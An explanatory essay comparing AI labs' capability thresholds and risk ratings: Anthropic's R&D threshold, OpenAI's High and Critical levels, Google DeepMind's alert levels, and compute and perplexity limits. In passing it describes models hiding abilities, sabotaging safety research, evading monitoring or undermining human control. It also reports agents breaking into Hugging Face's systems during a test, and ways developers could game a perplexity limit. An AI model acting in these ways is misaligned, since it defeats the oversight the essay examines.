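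The new wording could still be better. "Functionally substitute" gives evaluators something more definite to look for than "significantly", and scarce expertise may be the main limit on a weapons programme. But a company that changes a definition when its models are close to meeting the old one should publish the rating under both. Users of conflict data also need ratings under both versions when ACLED changes the indicators in its index. The Next Web also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not asked for one.

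For AI research, the change to a doubled pace meets METR's objection that progress could speed up without full automation. It also makes the threshold harder to observe, because staff can feel much more productive without the company's research moving twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

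Suppose AI makes some tasks four times as fast. If those tasks are 60% of the work, research as a whole moves 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold. At 70%, it moves 2.1 times as fast, which is above it. Few managers could say which share is right for their own department, and this calculation leaves out other limits, such as a shortage of computing power.

In August Anthropic said the pace of its research had not doubled, but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. On 9 November Anthropic's system card for its new model Mythos 5.2 said the model had not met the threshold, "though this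 assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that the system card and the filing can both be true. The card's judgment was about a single model, while the filing was based on what the company expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. That is correct, but it means the threshold now applies to a forecast. UCDP could not record a war in June just because it expected the thousandth death by December. Acting on a forecast makes good sense when a safeguard takes months to prepare, but it makes the label a much less informative record of what AI could do in November 2026.

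METR had unusually good access for its November work, including a private version of the risk report and a large amount of internal data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders who read METR's conclusion cannot repeat the coding behind it. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says much of the removed evidence could support several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

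Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the announcement by condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. They object to approaching the threshold at all, so measuring it more accurately would not satisfy them. On 30 November, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

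Little of the original scale is left. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) covers industry recommendations, safety goals, risk reports and governance in its main chapters, and the ASLs in an appendix of notes. In its February risk report, Anthropic still used ASL-2 and ASL-3 as names for sets of protections. A model can have ASL-3 protections, but its level no longer summarises how dangerous the company thinks it is.

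### An outside reader agrees for other reasons

Risk reports also include grades. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that models cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", which makes this another boundary case.

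Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that rating for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions after Anthropic's comments. Even so, a veto seriously limits an outside check, because readers would probably never hear about a blocked review.

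The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

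In a test of inter-coder agreement, Anthropic and METR would count as agreeing, since both chose "low". But their reasons imply different ratings for the next model. A more capable model with the same protections could also be rated low if good safeguards and training keep the risk low, but its rating should be higher if the risk is low now mainly because the models' abilities are limited. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

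## OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind still grade their models by capability level, which Anthropic has mostly stopped doing. Both have had to rate models whose test results fell close to a threshold. OpenAI has usually given such models the higher label as a precaution. Google DeepMind sets a second, lower threshold that should trigger an alert before a model reaches the dangerous level.

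### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels in each of three areas.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
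| **Cybersecurity** | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| **AI self-improvement** | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, for several months |

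OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have such safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Two careful evaluators could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help, "reasonably hardened" targets or "many" critical systems. The Critical level for self-improvement does include a number, which amounts to research moving five times as fast as in 2024. By the previous section's formula for overall speed-up, AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work to achieve that, even if it did its share instantly. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so a company whose research had sped up threefold would be past that threshold but well short of OpenAI's.

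OpenAI's framework also had low and medium levels until 2025, when the company removed them because they played no part in its decisions. This eliminated some unimportant boundary cases, but it also removed a label that could have shown that a model was getting close to High.

### Who assigns the level

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, leaders from across the company, then reviews the scores along with any other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or has not reached the level, or ask for deeper research such as a laboratory study. The group also recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

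The advisory group could measure inter-coder agreement with almost no extra work by having each member write down a level before the discussion. Ratings of one model would provide little evidence, but OpenAI releases new models every few months and rates each in three areas, so the group would have a usable record within a few years.

OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses. Its ratings of models whose capability level was in doubt show most clearly which it prefers when it cannot have both.

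### Treated as High

In June 2025 OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

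OpenAI did the same in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that this was its first release treated as High in cybersecurity, and that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. OpenAI restricted access as a result. According to Fortune (2026), paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed full access for software developers who might automate it at scale. It also put the riskier security work behind extra safeguards, including a programme for vetted professionals.

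In both cases OpenAI took precautions because it was uncertain, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. That is reasonable for a new model, but the uncertainty about biology has lasted much longer than one release. OpenAI also treated its later flagship models as High, including the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026 (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026)). Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, it still described its High rating of GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, as a precaution. The label stayed the same throughout that time, although the evidence of danger may have become much stronger.

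The label also tends to lose its qualification. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes in its biology section that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", but states in its summary of ratings that Astra "reaches" the High level.

### The Midas Project's complaint

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore California law. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and bans misleading statements about compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that the group said a High rating in cybersecurity required special safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

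OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the system card, where it had tried to clarify what it meant. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

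Three passages in the framework bear on the dispute.

| Passage | What it requires or describes | Does it mention autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards for High in cybersecurity** | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | No |
| **Risks of High in cybersecurity** | Models that get around OpenAI's monitoring could undermine its control of all other risks | Yes, "in conjunction with" it |
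| **Response to long-range autonomy** | A report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any area | Yes, as the heading |

The Midas Project's reading fits the list of safeguards, which is unconditional. OpenAI's reading fits the description of the risk, and it makes some practical sense because a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to defeat the company's monitoring. The passage on autonomy can support either reading, since it may apply only to models with long-range autonomy or may require a report for every model rated High in anything. Under the second interpretation, it would already have applied to ChatGPT agent.

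OpenAI could have fixed the wording earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High rating in cybersecurity, but qualified this with "probably".

The Midas Project had the better reading of the text, because a company that wants a requirement to be conditional should state the condition in the requirement. But its complaint also had a weak point, because the safeguards are for "large-scale internal deployment". Whether OpenAI broke the rule therefore depends on how widely its own staff were using the model, not on the public release alone.

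OpenAI's reading also raises the question of how sure the company had to be that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it was unsure whether the model had reached that level. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, the model would have needed the extra safeguards unless OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy. The company advertised the model as able to take on "long-running tasks", which makes autonomy in the framework's sense harder to rule out but does not establish it.

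California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, does not appear to have announced any finding on the complaint. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Separating the two documents should make the legal commitments clearer, but it could also help OpenAI argue that a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework is voluntary.

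### The first Critical rating

When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it was already dealing with a security incident. Agents based on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both developments as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

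OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the main evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it remembered. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws along the way. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

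OpenAI chose the higher level, although a strict evaluator could object that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. This time it said that the model met the threshold, not only that it might, as before.

Later results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are further evidence of a large difference between Astra and its predecessor. The institute tested whether models could mount new kinds of attack on a hardened corporate network, which is close to the second way of reaching Critical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 12 tests before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed all 12. With a gap that wide, evaluators could disagree widely about where the threshold lies and still agree on each model's label.

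It was harder to determine what OpenAI had to do while it was unsure of Astra's rating. Its framework calls for a halt to development at Critical until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra, it still described the update as future work. It had stopped any work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules but allowed other work to continue. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

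OpenAI could reasonably argue that its August security rules were the safeguards the framework required. But when it was unsure whether a model had reached High, it had applied everything that High requires, whereas doubt about Critical led to stronger security and a partial pause. A complete halt would have been far more disruptive than restricting some customers' access. If a framework has no rule for what follows when a company "cannot rule out" a level, the company has to decide at the point when a strict answer would be most disruptive.

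OpenAI released two more models on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives their ratings.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** (July 2026) | High | High | Below High |
| **GPT-6 Astra** (September 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** (November 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
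| **GPT-6.2 Astra** (November 2026) | Critical | High | High |

The unchanged biology rating fits an outside assessment by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability. It also found that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. Both versions had the same rating because it describes what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards.

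### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when it has the minimum abilities it would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way if nobody added safeguards. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level, which it defines as a flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, the company tied the threshold to a specific set of tests. The current version also allows expert opinion and other information to count, so an alert can now depend on judgement as well as on a score.

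Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber attacks in 2025. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same alert threshold in 2026, again without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms and policies.

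The two alerts may not mean quite the same thing. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, say Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions of the critical levels that September, between the two models. Even if the definitions had stayed the same, readers would need the scores to tell how much closer the newer model is to a critical level, because the alert is on for both.

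An alert does not by itself require new safeguards. Google DeepMind first assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually include safeguards, but if the model is still "distant" from the critical level, it can include moving the alert threshold instead. A new model such as Gemini 4 needs a full assessment before its first external release, not counting low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion about risk. Deciding whether they have takes a further judgement, and a mistake could mean that nobody checks the model against either threshold.

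### What a margin changes

The alert threshold has to be far enough below the critical level to allow for both how much a model may improve before the next assessment and how far the tests may understate what it can already do.

alert threshold = critical level − expected improvement − possible test error

Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80 points on some test. If models gain up to 15 points between assessments and the test may score them 5 points too low, the alert threshold should be 60. If progress doubles to 30 points, the threshold should drop to 45. Under Google's framework, the company can test more often or adjust the threshold when progress is too fast for the existing margin.

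The margin creates a second set of boundary cases. A model that scores 61 sets off the alert and one that scores 59 does not, although the difference may be within the test's margin of error. But mistakes at the alert threshold usually do less harm than mistakes at the critical level. A false alarm leads to an extra review, while a miss does serious damage only if the model also passes the critical level before anyone notices.

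Two checks are also better than one if they fail for different reasons. If each independently has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, both will miss it 1% of the time. But if both use the same tests, and the company has not found the best way to bring out the model's abilities, both may miss it for the same reason.

The figure of 80 is the weak part of the calculation. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels in words, so nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to one, and the size of the margin is partly a guess. This matters most when the company considers raising an alert threshold that a model has just passed. Raising it will sometimes be right, because the test was easier than the real task. But a company could raise the threshold after every alert, and each time the model would seem safely below the critical level. If the company published the old and new thresholds with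 the model's score, outsiders could see whether this was happening.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which Flynn and colleagues describe as a way to catch less extreme risks sooner. A tracked level comes with its own safeguards, unlike an alert threshold. There is one tracked level for weapons of mass destruction and one for misalignment, but none for cyber attacks.

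Google DeepMind's tracked level for misalignment is unusually well worded. A model reaches it when it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Because the definition includes doubt, the label means the same thing whether the company has proof of danger or only lacks proof of safety. OpenAI defines High by what a model can do, so it has to add "treated as" whenever it is unsure whether a model qualifies.

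### Two thresholds for help with a weapon

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people without great skill or resources make a biological weapon. OpenAI calls its threshold High. Google DeepMind's is a Critical Capability Level called "CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1".

| | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 |
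|---|---|---|
| **Who gets the help** | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| **Compared with** | The tools available in 2021 | Having no generative AI |
| **Type of weapon** | Known biological or chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
| **Result** | The novice can create the threat | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

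The comparison points are similar and sensible. If evaluators compared each new model with the AI tools already on sale, every model might seem to add only a little, even if the tools had become very dangerous over several years.

The two companies differ more on who gets the help. A rich beginner counts as a novice under OpenAI's definition but may have too many resources to fit Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's definition also covers a trained virologist with a small budget, who is not a novice. A model that helped only one of these people could cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

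The results differ most of all. OpenAI asks whether a novice could create the threat, while Google DeepMind asks about expected harm, which also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%. The expected harm would rise by ten deaths a year. One evaluator could say the model had reached the level because the attack would be severe. Another could say it had not, because ten deaths are far from severe on the scale these frameworks use. (OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.)

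The names are also easy to misread. In biology, Google DeepMind's "Critical" is closer to OpenAI's "High" than to OpenAI's "Critical", which a model reaches only if it can help an expert create a new threat or do the work itself. A headline saying that a Google model had reached Critical in biology would sound more alarming than one saying that an OpenAI model had reached High, even if the two models were equally capable.

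### GPT-6 Astra under both frameworks

OpenAI used four tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra should count as High in biology. The tests cover laboratory skills, particularly working out why experiments fail. Astra refused some questions because of its safety training, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals as correct |
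|---|---|---|---|
| **Virology problems** | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| **Errors in published procedures** | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| **Practical knowledge that is rarely written down** | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| **Errors in unpublished procedures** | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests with the adjustment and on two without it. OpenAI is considering retiring the tests of practical knowledge and unpublished procedures because models now do too well on them for the scores to be informative. If it ignored those two tests, Astra would be above the threshold on one of the remaining tests and below it on the other.

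The test of practical knowledge has 60 questions, and Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have needed to get ten of those 16 right to reach 80%. That seems likely, since it got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, unless it tended to refuse the hardest ones. OpenAI's adjustment is generous, but it probably did not change the result.

The thresholds depend on small groups of people. For three of the tests, OpenAI set the threshold at the score of an expert who did better than about 80% of the others. Only 12 experts took the test on unpublished procedures, so one or two of them largely determined its threshold. Astra's margin of 12 points was wide enough that this made little difference, but a model that scored 37% would have been a boundary case.

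OpenAI combined these results with other evidence, including earlier laboratory studies, and rated Astra High. An evaluator applying Google DeepMind's definition to the same scores might conclude only that Astra had reached the alert threshold. The tests measure how well the model answers questions, not whether a group with modest resources would succeed in the laboratory or how many groups would try. According to OpenAI's summary in the system card, Astra also produced the first answer SecureBio had seen get full marks on a test of evading DNA screening, but the reviewers were unsure whether the method would work in practice.

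Another evaluator could use the same evidence to place Astra at Google DeepMind's tracked level, arguing that it created a material risk of a smaller attack. A third could reasonably choose the critical level, since an attack that would cause severe harm needs only a small chance of success to qualify. Astra's published results in biology therefore fit one level in OpenAI's framework and at least three positions in Google DeepMind's, mainly because evaluators have to estimate more to judge expected harm than to judge whether a model can help a novice.

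OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical level in biology, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. On a test of predicting which modified viral shells would assemble properly, it scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI introduced the other three tests with this model and called their thresholds preliminary. Astra was also far below the thresholds on two older tests that OpenAI was retiring, so the change of tests did not affect the rating.

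In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI's framework has the finer distinction. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical, but Google DeepMind has only one critical level for cyber attacks, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. Both OpenAI models might qualify, and they would then get the same label even though AISI found that one completed 11 tests and the other completed none.

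Models at the same level could still have different safeguards, because both companies can take their rivals into account. Google DeepMind may decide that a release adds little risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. OpenAI may relax its requirements in a similar situation, but only if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

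## Training compute and perplexity: single numbers as thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their capability levels mostly in words, which leaves evaluators more room to disagree than a single number would. Two laws already sort AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

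### Two lines in law

The European Union's AI Act sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10²⁶.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| **Label** | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Frontier model |
| **Main duties** | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
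| **Can a developer contest the label?** | Yes | The law has no procedure for it |
| **Can a model below the line get the label?** | Yes, if the European Commission designates it | No |

In the EU, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that the model will cross it, which can be before training ends. The developer can then argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it might show that a long training run had gone badly and left the model far behind others on standard tests. The label stays unless the developer persuades the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users, among other criteria. It can therefore correct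 both false alarms and misses, whereas in California a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the definition regardless of its capabilities.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate compute from the model or from the machines:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to adjust that parameter based on the result. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the EU line, while training it on 17 trillion would put it just over.

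The second formula depends on utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 30 days. At 40% utilisation they perform 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 38% they perform 9.8 × 10²⁴. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ may have exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold.

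The laws also have to specify which operations count. Both include later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The EU also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data, which SB 53's definition does not mention. The same model can therefore have a different total under each law, much as one war can have different death tolls in UCDP and Correlates of War.

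### How a fixed line drifts

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them far fewer. These included models that had advanced the state of the art. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reply notes that Anthropic's very largest models may still be above that threshold.

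IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes McCandlish's view that a rule based only on 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models. He says that relying on it left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation more credible.

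The compute threshold misses more models over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group, tries to separate this "software efficiency" from the effect of using more compute.

Such gains can quickly change what a fixed number means. If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today / *r*ᵗ

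Take an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, with two invented rates of progress.

| Yearly fall | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it takes less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3-fold** | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 2 years |
| **10-fold** | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | About 1 year |

Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold every year to keep it at the same level of ability, and it would gradually cover smaller companies and university laboratories. The Commission can change the EU threshold. In California, a state agency is to advise each year on whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them.

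Training compute is useful for deciding which developers to examine first, but much less useful as the only test of whether a model is dangerous. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a very large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity.

### What perplexity measures

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

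perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose two models read the same line of four tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average of −ln *p* | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 2.30 |
| **Model B** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.93 |

Model A is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. Model B did better only on the last token, which gave it a lower perplexity. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on ability would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

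OpenAI publishes the average in the second-to-last column, known as log-perplexity or pretraining loss, measured on a sample of its own internal code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7.

Perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. If another company's software split the same line into three tokens instead of four, and its model gave the whole line the same probability as Model A, its perplexity would be 3.03 instead of 2.30. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve this, but developers would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

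### The case for a common limit

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. He concludes that progress in this process should be a strong indicator of progress in AI as a whole. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

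On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman had already welcomed Pachocki's essay. He hoped developers could agree to common limits and thought discussing perplexity could help them set safety standards, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

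Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the model's perplexity will improve even though its compute can stay the same or fall, so a limit on perplexity would still apply. Perplexity also remains useful after models have reached top marks on a test. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A developer can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning turns the raw model into something that can act on its own.

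*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that log-perplexity in OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Outsiders could not have seen this change in OpenAI's compute. At the old rate, a developer would have taken four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below the current value, compared with less than eight months at the new rate.

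Part of that change could be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's more basic objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Developers could agree to stop at 0.70 without knowing what a model at that level could do.

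### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this argument, including scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

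| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | About 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | About 0.88 | 137 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | On Anthropic's own scale | 130 |
| **Claude 3.6 Sonnet** | Almost the same as 3.5 | 133 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | Almost the same as 3.5 | 140 |

An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". On that view, a low loss is a good reason to require safeguards, which shouldn't be waived just because a model's loss is high. The EU's Court of Justice treated casualty ratios the same way when it ruled on asylum claims.

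Anthropic's newest data support Pachocki more. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the company's loss curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. So loss does reflect the recent gains, although it did not reflect most of the progress in the years when reinforcement learning drove that progress.

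A developer could also game a limit on perplexity by making its model's perplexity look high. It could leave most computer code out of pretraining so that the model scores badly on a test made of code, then teach it to program afterwards. It could also choose a harder test text. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so Kaplan says only the shapes of their curves can be compared. An outsider would have trouble noticing either method without access to the raw model and the training data.

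Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining could encourage developers to train smaller models and then apply much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI's history suggests that this shift would be feasible. Mowshowitz reads the data as showing that its pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training, even though no agreement had forced the company to work that way. Lorica reports a further objection from Anthropic, that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models.

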